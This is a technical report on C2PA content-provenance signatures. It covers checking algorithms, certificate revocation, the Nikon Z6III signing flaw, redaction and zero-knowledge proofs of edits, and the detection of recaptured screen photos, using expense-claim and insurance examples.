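A registrar can cause harm by approving a false key or refusing a genuine one. For an employer checking expense receipts, the most likely culprit is an insider who sells false certificates to fraudsters, since no government will pressure a registrar over an expense claim. Government pressure is a greater risk when a photograph could embarrass the government or when an insurance dispute involves a state-owned company.

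A government that wanted a forgery to pass could order an authority in its territory to certify the key used to sign it. Under C2PA, certification by one authority is enough. The forged picture would carry a certificate traceable to that authority, which would risk its place on the list if anyone exposed the fraud. An order to Apple to add a false sensor key would leave no such trace for outsiders. A log would make the false entry public, though the government might count on nobody recognising it as false.

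Refusing to certify genuine devices attracts less attention. Google could stop issuing certificates to a whole Pixel model, and those phones would no longer produce trusted pictures once they had used up their stored certificates. Google would find it harder to single out one person, whereas Apple could refuse a particular sensor. The keeper of a public directory can also delete a key, but anyone with an older copy would see that it was missing.

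The effects of a refusal could spread without anyone making a further decision. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that C2PA's records are meant to be exchanged automatically between all kinds of systems, from small open-source tools to huge content networks. If an insurer's software automatically rejected every photograph without a trusted signature, a customer whose phone was no longer on the list might never get a person to look at the claim. Insurers can avoid this by asking for other evidence when a signature is missing.

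### When the maker closes

Phones and cameras can outlast the companies that made them. If the company that keeps a public directory goes out of business, existing copies of the directory still work, but nobody adds new keys or removes stolen ones. A liquidator might also sell the directory's signing key, and the buyer could then add any key it liked. The company should destroy the signing key before any sale, or hand it to a body that has agreed to take over the directory.

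With certificates, the effect depends on who issues them. A camera with a certificate from an outside authority can keep signing until the certificate expires. A phone that uses one certificate per photograph can sign only until its reserve runs out, unless another authority takes over. Verifiers can still check earlier photographs from either device if the photographs have a trusted timestamp and the verifiers have kept the old authority's certificate.

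Birthmark's ledger would keep its old records as long as enough operators continued to run it. But new pictures need the maker's approval, so its cameras would drop out of the system unless someone else took over its private list.

Apple is unlikely to close soon, but it could end the service that develops reference images. If it did, people could still check finished images with Apple's public key and suitable software, but they could not check undeveloped negatives. An insurer should therefore ask for the finished image at the start of any claim that may take years to settle.

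## How a photograph is checked, and how trust is withdrawn

An employer's software has to check each photograph it receives against whichever list of genuine keys the employer relies on. Most of the check is arithmetic with a yes or no answer. The part that has worked worst in practice is finding out whether anyone has withdrawn trust from the camera since it signed the photograph.

### The check as an algorithm

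Suppose the employee photographs the 84-euro receipt with a Pixel 10 on 12 November 2026 and uploads the original file, and the employer checks it on 16 November. Version 2.3 of C2PA's specification does not fix the order of the checks, but this order works:

1. Look for a manifest, the signed record attached to the file. If there are several, the last one describes the file as it is now.
2. Compute the hash of the image without the manifest's own bytes, and compare it with the hash in the manifest.
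3. Compute the hash of each assertion, and compare it with the one listed in the claim.
4. Take the phone's public key from its certificate and run Verify(public key, H(claim), s).
5. Follow the certificate to its issuer, and to that issuer's own issuer if necessary, until the chain reaches an authority on the trust list.
6. Check the timestamp, and confirm that its time falls within the certificate's validity period.
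7. Find out whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, which means withdrawing it before its expiry date.
8. Read what the assertions state about how the picture came about and what edits followed.

If an employee changes 84 to 184 in a signed photograph of a receipt, the photograph fails step 2. If the employee also writes the new hashes into the manifest, it fails step 4, because the employee doesn't have the private key to sign the changed manifest. If the employee instead signs an AI-generated receipt with a key and certificate they made themselves, the image passes the first four steps but fails step 5.

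The first seven steps boil down to two lines, in which t is the time in the timestamp and "start" and "end" are the certificate's dates:

valid = hashes match, and Verify = true, and start ≤ t ≤ end, and not revoked

trusted = valid, and the chain reaches a listed authority

Without a timestamp, the software has to use the current time for t, so the photograph stops passing when the certificate expires. Entries on the trust list can have their own start and end dates, so C2PA can stop trusting an authority's new signatures while still trusting its old ones.

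Step 8 is easy to forget because the software has usually shown a reassuring result by then. Image generators also attach manifests, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. If a generator signs with a certificate from a listed authority, its pictures pass as trusted, even though their manifests truthfully state that AI made them. An expense system that paid out on every trusted receipt would therefore pay for AI-generated ones too. The employer's rule has to require that a photograph is both trusted and captured by a camera.

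The hash in step 2 can also exclude parts of the file other than the manifest. C2PA allows this so that people can remove private details later. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the Pixel 10 Pro stored the location in a part of the file that the hash did not cover. They changed the location in a signed photograph, and Proofmode Verify, an approved checking tool, displayed the false one without a warning. C2PA has a status code for such gaps, but classes it as informational rather than as a failure. An insurer checking where a car was should rely on the displayed location only if the software confirms that the signature covers it.

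### Four outcomes

| Outcome | What the software found | What the employer can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Every check passed, and the issuer is on the trust list | An approved product signed this file, and nobody has changed the signed parts since |
| Valid, unknown issuer | The hashes and signature agree, but the issuer is not on the list | Somebody signed this file, possibly a forger |
| Broken | A hash, the signature or the certificate failed | This file cannot serve as proof, for a reason the employer still has to find out |
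| No signature | There is no manifest | Almost nothing |

Even the best outcome is about the record and not the dinner, because the software cannot test whether the assertions are true.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) mentions re-signing, which means replacing a picture's manifest with a new one that contains different statements. Anyone can do this with a home-made key, so a valid signature from an unknown issuer is weak evidence on its own, but it is stronger if the employer already knows the key. C2PA lets checking software keep a private "address book" of certificates the user trusts. The address book must start empty, and only the user can add to it. A company that issues its own phones could enter their certificates there.

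"Broken" covers several situations that call for different replies. The employee may have altered the total, or a messaging app may have compressed the picture. The certificate may have expired or the maker may have revoked it, and in either case the file could be untouched. An employer can tell a failed hash from an expired or revoked certificate by C2PA's status codes, but not by a red cross on a screen. If the hash fails, the employer can ask for the original file, which an honest employee usually still has on the phone.

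A missing signature is the outcome an accounts department will see most often. Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes remove the manifest, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, which calls the record "silent when absent". How little the absence proves depends on how many honest photographs arrive with their signatures intact. Take 1,000 receipts, of which 10 are unsigned AI fakes:

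| Honest receipts that arrive signed | Unsigned honest receipts | Unsigned fakes | Share of unsigned receipts that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 792 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 95% | about 50 | 10 | about 17% |

In the top row, the chance that an unsigned receipt is fake is barely above the 1% rate for all receipts. In the bottom row, an unsigned receipt is worth checking, though five out of six are still genuine. An employer that wants to treat a missing signature as evidence of fraud has to fix its own upload system first.

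### Who runs the checking tools

Anyone can check a C2PA photograph on a public website, such as the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify or Adobe's Inspect. An insurer could also build free software, such as c2patool, into its claims system. A website is enough for a handful of photographs, but an insurer with thousands is better off running its own installation, because it can then choose the trust list and require the optional checks.

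The result of a check can depend on the tool used. Golaszewski and colleagues found that one site could accept an image that another rejected, and that sites could give different results on whether AI had made it. C2PA allows the checking software to record which version of the specification and which trust list it used. An insurer should keep that record with the claim, or it may be unable to explain two years later why a photograph passed.

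Some camera makers run services that check photographs taken with their own cameras. Sony's service, Camera Verify, was open only to news organisations until 2 December 2026, when Sony extended it to individual photographers, according to Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. The photographer uploads a picture and receives a link to a web report, which shows that a compatible Sony camera took the picture, when it was taken, who issued the report and a summary of later edits. The report can also show that the camera photographed a three-dimensional scene and not a flat picture. The photographer sends the link to whoever needs proof. Ten camera models are compatible, and for individuals the service covers only still pictures.

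Every user needs a signing licence, which Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* lists at $24.99 a year. One report a month is free, with 30 extra in the first month, and a plan with 30 reports a month costs $7.99. Someone with a single insurance claim would pay only for the licence. But the owner has to install it before taking the picture, so a licence bought after a kitchen floods can't authenticate photographs taken before the flood.

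Unlike in the usual arrangement, the claimant orders the Camera Verify check and chooses which optional items appear in the report. A dishonest claimant could submit a genuine link for a photograph of a different dented bumper, or set up a website that looks like Sony's. The insurer should open the link on Sony's own site, compare the photograph there with the one in the claim, and ask for the signed file. Sony warns that the service verifies how a photograph was made but not whether the accompanying story is true.

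### Lists, queries and stored answers

A certificate normally expires on a fixed date. If a thief extracts a camera's key before then, the issuer can revoke the certificate, but this only helps if verifiers receive notice of the revocation. There are three usual ways to send that notice.

The issuer can publish a signed list of the serial numbers of all revoked certificates. Verifiers download it now and then and can use it offline. Everybody downloads the same list, so the issuer does not learn which photographs they are checking. The drawback is size. A serial number takes up to 20 bytes, so a list of a million revoked cameras with one certificate each needs about 20 MB. If a million phones each used a new certificate for 2,000 photographs a year, a full list would need

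1,000,000 × 2,000 × 20 bytes = 40 GB for each year

The issuer could shorten this by revoking the certificate it used to sign all the others, but that would also withdraw trust from every uncompromised phone under that certificate.

Alternatively, the verifier can ask the issuer about a single certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The answer is short and current, but the verifier needs a network connection, and the issuer learns that somebody is checking that certificate. On a Pixel, every photograph has its own certificate, so the issuer learns that somebody is checking that particular photograph.

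The camera can also check with the issuer that its certificate hasn't been revoked just before it signs, and store the response in the manifest. The verifier then doesn't need a connection, and doesn't reveal to the issuer which certificate it is checking. However, a response stored on 12 November won't reflect a theft discovered on 20 November.

C2PA recommends the stored answer, makes the query optional, and bars lists because of their size. If the software skips the query, gets no reply, or is told that the issuer does not know the certificate, it records only an informational code and can still report the photograph as trusted. A revoked certificate therefore causes a failure only if the software learns that it was revoked. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute the optional query to concern for privacy, but argue that checking for revocation is essential and that lists protect privacy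 much better than queries do. They seem to be right about cameras that keep one certificate for years, but C2PA's concern about size is harder to dismiss for the Pixel's single-use certificates.

An insurer can still be stricter by setting its software to query the status of every certificate and treat the check as incomplete until a reply arrives. A loss adjuster in a flooded house with no signal can check the hashes, the signature and the trust list, and the office can run the query before anyone pays. Repeating the whole check on the day of payment is sensible anyway, because a photograph that passed when the claim came in may no longer pass.

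### Honest photographs from before the compromise

Revoking a certificate need not condemn everything the camera ever signed. C2PA's test is whether the issuer had revoked the certificate "at the time of signing", and its security guidance explains that revocation can apply to some of a camera's signatures and not others, according to their timestamps. If r is the date from which the revocation applies, the rule is:

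accept the signature if t < r

This works well if someone knows when the key was compromised. Suppose a thief copies a camera's key on 3 June and the owner finds out on 20 August. If the issuer sets r to 20 August, eleven weeks of possible forgeries still pass. If it sets r to 1 January, five months of genuine photographs taken before the theft are no longer trusted. An issuer that knows only the date of discovery has to guess. For fraud prevention, the earlier date is probably the better guess, as long as insurers then ask the owner for other evidence instead of assuming fraud.

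The rule also depends on the original timestamp staying attached to the picture. Golaszewski and colleagues found that nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so someone can replace it without breaking the signature. An honest timestamp authority gives only the current time, so its replacement should make a picture look newer. That would not help a thief backdate a forgery, but it could give a genuine picture a date after r. A false earlier date would need a dishonest authority, or software that displays dates from untrusted authorities. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest putting the time inside the signed data.

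An insurer often has a simpler defence, because its own record of when a photograph arrived can serve as a timestamp. If the photograph arrived in March, nobody can have forged it with a key that a thief copied in June. This works only if nobody with an interest in the claim can alter the record.

### One photograph, one device or a whole model

The maker also has to decide how much to revoke. Suppose a flaw affects a model with a million cameras, each of which has taken 5,000 genuine photographs. Fifty owners have used the flaw to make 20 forgeries each. Investigators have found ten of the forgeries, from five cameras.

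| What the maker revokes | Forgeries it stops, out of 1,000 | Genuine photographs it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The ten forgeries | 10 | None |
| The five cameras | 100 | 25,000 |
| The whole model | 1,000 | 5 billion |

Apple built Reference Image so that it can revoke either a single photograph or every photograph from one sensor. Revoking one photograph would suit a fake from a phone that otherwise works properly. Revoking the sensor would suit a phone whose owner has extracted its key, because that owner could keep making forgeries that go undetected. If every sensor of one design had the same flaw, Apple would have to revoke them all or hope to catch the abusers one at a time.

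Apple signs all finished images with the same key, so a verifier cannot tell from the signature whether an image has been revoked. The viewing device presumably has to check a record that Apple keeps. To revoke images by sensor, Apple's system must also be able to link finished images to the sensor that took them, though outsiders cannot.

Revoking a Pixel certificate withdraws trust in exactly one photograph. Because Google has no records, it has no equivalent of Apple's second option for photographs already taken.

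### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon had to revoke all the certificates issued through its C2PA signing service, the Nikon Authenticity Service. The service launched on 27 August 2025 with firmware 2.00 for the Z6III, the first Nikon camera to support C2PA signing. It was officially a beta and open to the public, though Nikon aimed it mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust.

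Within days Adam Horshack, a photographer who owned two Z6IIIs, found that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reports that the camera's multiple exposure mode, which blends several pictures into one, accepted a picture from his other camera, on which he had not enabled signing. The camera then signed the composite, which read "Hacked by Horshack!" in red letters and passed the check on the Content Authenticity Initiative's public site. Over the following weeks he used the same flaw to get an entirely AI-made picture signed, the pug at the controls of an aeroplane. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen.

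Every step of the algorithm had worked. The hashes matched, the signature came from the camera's own key, and the certificate was genuine. Only the statement that the camera had captured the picture was false, and no verifier could have discovered that from the file.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Nikon Rumors published Nikon's notice the next day in *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). But the suspension only kept new users from getting certificates, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains. A camera that already had a certificate went on signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which deleted the certificate, so a forger could have kept signing photographs by leaving the camera unconnected.

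Later that month Nikon emailed its users about the revocation and told them that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". According to heise online's *Photo news*, Nikon also switched off its signature checking for all its cameras, not just the Z6III.

Other checking sites kept accepting the forgeries because their software could check for revoked certificates but didn't do so by default. When Horshack turned the check on, the software correctly rejected his forgeries. He asked the developers of c2patool to make the check standard. He thought Nikon had done everything it could.

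Golaszewski and colleagues report that more than six months after Nikon revoked the certificate, Adobe's Inspect still showed the signature on Horshack's AI picture as valid. Another approved tool, Verifieddit, showed it as invalid, but neither tool indicated that the certificate had been revoked. (They date the revocation to November 2025, but Nikon announced it in September, which fits better with six months having passed by April 2026.) Version 2.4 of the specification, released that April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. During those months, an insurer who checked a forgery like this with Inspect would have had its signature confirmed by one of the best-known companies in the field.

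The flaw probably did little actual harm. heise online reasons that hardly anyone was using the system yet, so few false pictures can have circulated. The revocation mostly hurt honest owners. Because the flaw had been there since the first day of the service, Nikon could not exempt earlier photographs, and a genuine photograph of storm damage from 1 September lost its proof along with the picture of the pug. Nikon might have been able to revoke only the multiple exposures if the manifests had recorded the shooting mode in a form the owner could not alter.

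PetaPixel proposed that the camera either refuse unsigned pictures in that mode or not sign multiple exposures at all. heise online wanted camera makers to test one another's new firmware for such gaps, even if this delayed a launch. That seems a good idea, because Horshack found the fault using just two cameras, and a competitor's engineers could have done the same before the release.

Nikon promised to announce when the service would resume. It was still disabled on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026), and on 2 December Stout wrote that it had not returned. The service ran for about nine days and has now been off for fifteen months. PetaPixel's remedies look too simple to take that long, so Nikon may have found problems beyond one shooting mode, or it may see little demand. Until the service returns, Z6III owners cannot sign new photographs in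 a way that a careful insurer would accept.

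## Cropping, redacting and compressing a signed photograph

Suppose the employee has lost the restaurant's receipt and photographs a printed bank statement instead, to show that 84 euros went to the restaurant on 12 November. The statement also shows the account number and a payment to a psychiatrist. Before uploading the signed photograph, the employee crops out the kitchen table and puts black bars over both details. The company's upload portal then compresses the file and drops the manifest. Any one of these steps stops the employer from checking the phone's signature, although nobody has tried to deceive anyone.

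Newspapers have the same difficulty. Datta, Chen and Boneh point out in *VerITAS* that news photographs are rarely published unedited, and that the Associated Press has a list of edits it considers acceptable. A useful scheme would allow the edits on such a list but reject a change from 84 to 184.

### A signed history of edits

Under C2PA, the editing program writes a new manifest and stores the old one with it, because the camera's signature is not valid for the edited file. C2PA's implementation guidance gives the example of a newspaper that opens a photograph from a signing camera, crops it and darkens its edges. The new manifest lists these actions and identifies the original photograph as the parent of the edited one.

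Call the original picture x and the edited one y. Leaving out some smaller fields, the two manifests for the bank statement are:

M₁ = (H(x), "captured by a camera", camera's signature)

M₂ = (H(y), H(M₁), "cropped and blacked out", editing program's signature)

The employer receives y and both manifests. The employer's software can check both signatures, compute H(y) and compare it with the value in M₂, but it can't compute H(x) because it doesn't have x. The main evidence that y came from x by cropping and blacking out is therefore the statement in M₂. The employer has to trust the program that made the statement and everyone who can use that program's private key.

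An employee who controls the program could open the signed photograph, change 84 to 184 and record only a crop. M₁ would still be genuine and the signature on M₂ would verify, so the employer would see a record of a real photograph that had only been cropped. Datta and colleagues add that open-source editors typically have no way to protect a signing key. Apple objects that C2PA can be compromised at any point in the editing chain without a viewer being able to detect it. Apple is promoting a competing product, but it is right about this. If an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into each of three programs, the chance of breaking into at least one is about 3%.

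The employer can reduce the risk by accepting edits only from programs on a server that the employee does not control. The camera's manifest may also contain a signed thumbnail of x. Comparing it with y would show if y were a completely different picture, but a thumbnail is probably too small to show whether a payment was 84 or 184 euros. According to C2PA (2026), version 2.3 of the standard lets programs describe resizing, markup and redactions more specifically, though this only helps if the program describes its edits accurately.

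C2PA's specification uses "redaction" to mean removing an assertion, such as the location or the thumbnail, from an old manifest, not blacking out pixels. The camera signed only a list of the assertions' hashes, so its signature still verifies if an editing program deletes the location but leaves its hash in the list. The new manifest has to name what was removed, and the program may not remove the image's hash or the record of edits. Someone could try to recover a deleted date by hashing every possible date until one matched, so C2PA lets the camera add 16 or 32 random bytes to an assertion before hashing it.

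Deleting the location also deprives the employer of useful evidence. In *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Awan and Collomosse (2026) replace the location with a proof that it lies within some distance of a public point. An employee could use this to show that a photograph was taken within 500 metres of the restaurant without giving the exact spot. The proof takes seconds to make and milliseconds to check.

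### Sending the original as well

The employer can avoid trusting the editing program by asking for the signed original as well as the edited copy. Software checks the camera's signature on the original and then compares the two images. If the copy has only been cropped, every pixel in it should match a pixel in the original. Compression changes most pixels slightly, but an added digit turns a patch of white paper black, which software can easily detect.

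Version 2.3 of C2PA allows an edited file to contain the original. Under the specification, the checking software compares the original's hash with the one in the new manifest. A match confirms only which original the editing program included, so the employer still needs to check that a camera signed it.

For compression and most cropping, a simpler solution is for the portal to check the original file's signature and store the file before making a small copy for the accounts department. This needs no new cryptography and is probably the best investment for an employer or insurer that wants to use signed photographs. Apple's digital negative similarly preserves the original while the owner edits an ordinary copy.

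The original bank statement shows the employee's account number and a payment to a psychiatrist, so an employee who wants to hide these from the employer cannot send it.

A camera could allow for this by signing the picture in small blocks:

hᵢ = H(block i, random bytes), s = Sign(private key, H(h₁, h₂, ..., hₙ))

To hide a block, the employee sends its hash instead of its pixels. The employer's software hashes the visible blocks, combines those hashes with the ones sent for the hidden blocks, and checks the signature on the whole list. A photograph of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels has 47,628 blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. If the account number covers 160 of them, the hidden hashes take up only 5 KB.

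Cryptographers call this a redactable signature. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) describes a signature for JPEG files that survives cropping, and reports that it is faster and smaller than the more general method below. Signing blocks does not work for shrinking or blurring, because these edits calculate new pixels, and nobody can predict beforehand what size a newspaper will want. The camera would also have to sign the blocks when it takes the photograph, whereas C2PA cameras sign a hash of the file.

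### Proving an edit without showing the original

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. For the bank statement, the employee's computer would prove:

there are a picture x and a signature s such that

Verify(camera's public key, H(x), s) = true, and y = redact(x)

The employer sees y, the public key and the proof, but neither x nor s. If the employee had changed 84 to 184 in y, redaction alone could not turn any photograph signed by the camera into y, so the computer could not make a valid proof. The employer therefore no longer has to trust the editing program.

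The method works by turning the edit into arithmetic. Take a strip of four grey pixels, of which the middle two belong to the account number. Multiplying a pixel by 1 keeps it, and multiplying by 0 makes it black:

x = (210, 35, 40, 205)

mask = (1, 0, 0, 1)

y = (210, 0, 0, 205)

The employee's computer first sends a commitment to x, a short value that fixes x without revealing it. Only then does the employer's software choose four random numbers, say 5, 2, 7 and 3, and it combines the pixels of y into one sum:

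5 × 210 + 2 × 0 + 7 × 0 + 3 × 205 = 1,665

The employee's computer has to prove that the committed x, after masking, gives the same sum. If the employee had changed the last pixel of y to 206, the sum for y would be 1,668 and the two sums would differ. Someone who does not know the random numbers in advance could make several errors cancel out only by luck, and real systems draw from so many numbers that the chance is negligible. Further steps prove the sum without revealing the pixels. In practice, the software derives the random numbers from a hash of the messages so far, so the employee can attach the finished proof to the picture.

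### From tiny pictures to full-size photographs

Naveh and Tromer built the first working version, PhotoProof, in 2016. It allowed cropping, rotation, flipping, and changes to brightness and contrast. Each new proof could build on the previous one, so a second editor did not need the original photograph.

On a desktop computer, the prototype took 306 seconds to make a proof for a picture of 128 by 128 pixels and needed a 2.6 GB file of mathematical data. Checking the proof took half a second, and the proof was under 3 KB. A 12-megapixel phone photograph has more than 700 times as many pixels as that test picture. *ZK-IMG*, from 2022, was about 100 times faster, according to Datta and colleagues, but its largest test picture had only 0.9 megapixels.

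Proving the edit takes fairly little computation. Proving that the hidden x has the hash that the camera signed takes much more, because SHA-256 scrambles bits in a way that takes an enormous number of equations to describe, and x can be 90 MB before compression. VerITAS therefore has the camera use a different hash, which multiplies the pixels by a large fixed table of numbers and adds up the results. This hash is secure only if the inputs are small, so the proof must also show that every pixel value lies between 0 and 255.

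Datta and colleagues tested VerITAS on a server with 131 GB of memory. For a 30-megapixel photograph, proving the hash took 24 minutes and checking that proof took more than three. A variant cut the check to 0.22 seconds, but making the proof took an hour and cost an estimated $2.42. The two versions' hash proofs were 4.6 KB and 28 KB. Proving a crop added 2.3 minutes, after 2.6 minutes of setup. The proofs of edits are 100 to 200 KB and take about two seconds to check in a browser.

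Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026), in *HyperVerITAS*, moved the work to a laptop with 36 GB of memory. They also compared their system with TilesProof-MT, which proves a picture tile by tile, and with the one that Dziembowski, Ebrahimi and Hassanizadeh (2025), in *VIMz*, had proposed. Each had to prove that a picture was a crop of half a signed 33-megapixel photograph:

| System | Time to make the proof | Memory | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
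|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperVerITAS | 6.7 minutes | 27 GB | 63 seconds | 363 MB |
| TilesProof-MT | 30 minutes | 3 GB | 5 minutes | 129 KB |
| VIMz | 112 minutes | 9 GB | 0.5 seconds | 11 KB |

VerITAS ran out of memory on the same laptop above 4 megapixels. HyperVerITAS is the fastest, but its proof is more than three times the size of the uncompressed photograph, which is impractical for an expense claim. Another version of it makes proofs of about 56 KB but worked only up to 8 megapixels. VIMz proofs are the smallest and the quickest to check, but making one takes two hours on a laptop, which is probably too long for most employees claiming 84 euros.

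These systems also leave out compression, the most common edit. A proof is about the exact pixels of y, so if the portal compresses y afterwards, the proof fails just as a signature would. *Verifiable Compression of Images* (Zhang, Zhou and Bünz, 2026) presents the first practical way to prove JPEG compression on a personal device. For a picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, or about 2 megapixels, the system takes 47 seconds, or 2 seconds if the camera signs a polynomial commitment, a kind of fingerprint that suits these proofs but takes more work to compute than an ordinary hash. VerITAS needed 227 seconds on the same hardware for a simple resize.

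Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in VIMz that let a forger make valid proofs for unauthorised images, and they supplied a fix. A program can have such a flaw even when the mathematics of its proof system is sound, and an employer would have no way to notice. That is a good reason not to rely on such software when paying large claims until more people have tried to break it.

### How practical the proofs are now

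Speed is no longer the main obstacle, at least for someone with a good laptop and a few minutes to spare. The larger problem is that what cameras sign does not match what VerITAS needs. C2PA permits only SHA-2 hashes, such as SHA-256, so a camera that follows the standard cannot use VerITAS's hash. The camera's signature also covers the bytes of a compressed file, while VerITAS starts from pixel values. *Trust Nobody* (Della Monica, Visconti and colleagues, 2025) offers a version that works with C2PA's own hashes and signatures on an ordinary computer, but it is less efficient than the paper's other version, which uses special hashes and signatures.

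Commercial tools lag behind the research. Succinct, which makes the signing camera kit ZCAM, already uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a photograph is authentic. It warns in its documentation that these proofs fail once someone edits the picture, and lists proofs of edits as future work.

For the bank statement, it is much simpler for the employee to cover the account number with a strip of paper before taking the photograph. The number never appears in the picture the phone signs, so the ordinary check works and the 27 GB of memory isn't needed. This method fails only when the employee can't photograph the subject again, as with a flooded kitchen that has since dried out, or notices the private detail too late.

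### What a black bar can hide

The employer learns nothing about the details an employee hides, whether with paper or with mathematics. Suppose the restaurant refunded the 84 euros on 14 November. An employee who blacks out the refund as well as the account number can still prove that the picture is a redacted copy of a signed original. The visible payment is real, but the expense claim is false because the restaurant has returned the money.

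The employer could require the whole column of amounts to stay visible and allow redaction only of names and account numbers. A line reading "+84.00" would then give the accounts department a reason to ask about it. But the employer would also see the employee's salary and the amount of every other payment, so some people will reasonably refuse and look for other evidence.

Cropping is harder to notice than a black bar because it leaves no mark. VerITAS reveals to the verifier which edit was made, so an employer can find out how much of the photograph is missing. PhotoProof hides even which edit was made, which protects the photographer but is unsuitable for an employer, who should know whether the bottom half of the page has been cropped out.

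Even a change of brightness can remove evidence. PhotoProof allows an editor to add a number to every pixel value, with anything above 255 becoming 255. Suppose the bank has printed "pending" in light grey beside the payment:

| Part of the page | Value before | Value after adding 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Black print | 30 | 105 |
| Grey "pending" | 180 | 255 |
| White paper | 240 | 255 |

Adjusting the brightness or contrast of a photographed bank statement can make the word "pending" vanish while the amount remains easy to read. The proof is still valid, because the editor made only permitted changes. A list of permitted edits therefore needs tighter limits for financial documents than for news photographs, and for bank statements it might be wise to leave out brightness and contrast altogether.

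### When the manifest goes missing

All these methods assume that the signed record reaches the employer. An employer can test its own portal by uploading a signed photograph, downloading the stored copy and comparing the two hashes. Matching hashes show that the file is intact, but if they differ, the portal may have removed the manifest, compressed the picture again, or both. Each route that employees use, including email and the phone app, is worth testing separately because each may treat files differently.

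If somebody has kept a copy of the manifest elsewhere, C2PA provides two ways to find it. An invisible watermark hides a code in the pixels, and software can use the code to look up the manifest. C2PA (2024) presented a browser that used watermarks to find credentials stored in the cloud. A fingerprint summarises what the picture looks like, and software searches a database for a similar fingerprint. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes DECORAIT, a fingerprinting system that can find a picture's record even after visual editing.

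A simple way to fingerprint a picture is to shrink it to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares and record whether each is brighter than the average, which gives 64 bits. A compressed copy might differ from the original in one or two bits, and an unrelated picture in about 32. The software accepts any picture that differs in fewer bits than a chosen limit, perhaps five.

This tolerance makes recovery possible, but it also makes the match weak evidence. If the employee changes 84 to 184, the extra digit covers a tiny part of one square, so all 64 bits will probably stay the same. The search then leads from the forged picture to the genuine photograph's manifest. C2PA forbids using such a match in place of the exact hash. The forged picture would not match the exact hash in the recovered manifest, but neither would a copy of the genuine photograph that the portal had compressed.

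*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* warns that a forger can also deliberately craft a picture whose fingerprint matches that of a genuine one, so that it inherits the genuine picture's history. With watermarks, a forger could copy the code from a real photograph into a fake. Awan and Collomosse propose checking that the picture's fingerprint is also close to the original's, and use a zero-knowledge proof to keep the original's fingerprint private. This should catch a watermark pasted into a completely different picture, but a changed digit would probably still pass.

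An employer who recovers a manifest this way learns that a similar signed photograph exists and roughly where to look for it. The employer can then ask the employee for the original file and compare the amounts.

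## Photographs of screens and forged prints

An employer who receives the original file can confirm that nobody has edited it since the camera signed it. But an employee could ask an image generator for a restaurant receipt for 184 euros, print it and photograph the print with a Pixel 10. Even if the private key stays in the phone's chip, the phone has every security update and the file reaches the accounts department intact, the employer still receives a genuine, validly signed photograph of a forged receipt.

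Better key storage or an earlier signature can't stop a phone from signing a photograph of a screen or forged print, because every part of the phone is working as designed. According to InfoQ, developers cited photographs of screens as an objection to Apple's Reference Image. Sony concedes that a signature alone cannot show whether the camera was pointed at a real subject or a monitor.

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of forged identity documents, distinguishes two ways of submitting a fake. In an injection attack, the forger feeds a digital file into the system without using a camera, while in a presentation attack, the forger holds a fake up to a real camera. A company that requires signed photographs makes injection much harder, so the remaining forgers will mostly turn to presentation attacks.

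### Three separate claims

An insurer that pays for a dented bumper on the strength of a signed photograph is relying on three claims: that a sensor recorded this light, that the light came from a bumper and not from a picture of one, and that the bumper belongs to the insured car and got its dent in the accident the customer described. Each safeguard supports only some of them:

| Safeguard | A sensor recorded this light | The light came from the object, not from a picture of it | The object is what it purports to be |
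|---|---|---|---|
| Signature by the camera app, with attestation | Yes, unless someone controls the operating system | No | No |
| Signature by the sensor | Yes, even then | No | No |
| Apple's neural-network check of the sensor data | Some support | Unknown | No |
| Trusted timestamp | Limits when | No | Only if the dates conflict |
| Detector for screen patterns | No | Sometimes | No |
| Depth check | No | Yes, if the object has depth | No |
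| Signature by the document's issuer | No | No | Yes, for the document's contents |

A photograph of a monitor satisfies Apple's promise of "a real photograph, captured by a real sensor in an iPhone camera". Gregory notes that Apple's paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis checks for such recapture, although specialist camera apps have done so for some time.

### The traces a screen leaves

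People are bad at spotting recaptured photographs. In *Scoop*, Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025) showed 43 students 16 photographs, half of them taken of large, high-quality televisions, and asked which were which. The students were right 50.15% of the time, no better than chance, even though they knew that some of the photographs were recaptures. An accounts clerk checking receipts would not have that warning.

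Software can look for physical traces. The best known is moiré, a pattern of broad bands or ripples. A screen is a grid of tiny lights and a sensor is a grid of detectors, so the two can drift in and out of step. If the image of each screen pixel is 1.05 detectors wide, the bands repeat every

1 / (1 − 1/1.05) = 21 detectors

*Mitigating S-RAHA* (Sood, Natgunanathan and colleagues, 2026) lists other signs, including uneven brightness, softer edges, shifted colours and distorted shapes. The screen's glass may also reflect a lamp. Tone mapping can leave a trace too, because a photograph shown on a screen and photographed again is tone-mapped twice.

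The focusing distance that Friedman wanted his camera to print is a further clue. If the photograph shows a street but the lens focused at 60 centimetres, the camera probably photographed a screen or a print. This doesn't help with receipts, which people photograph from close up anyway.

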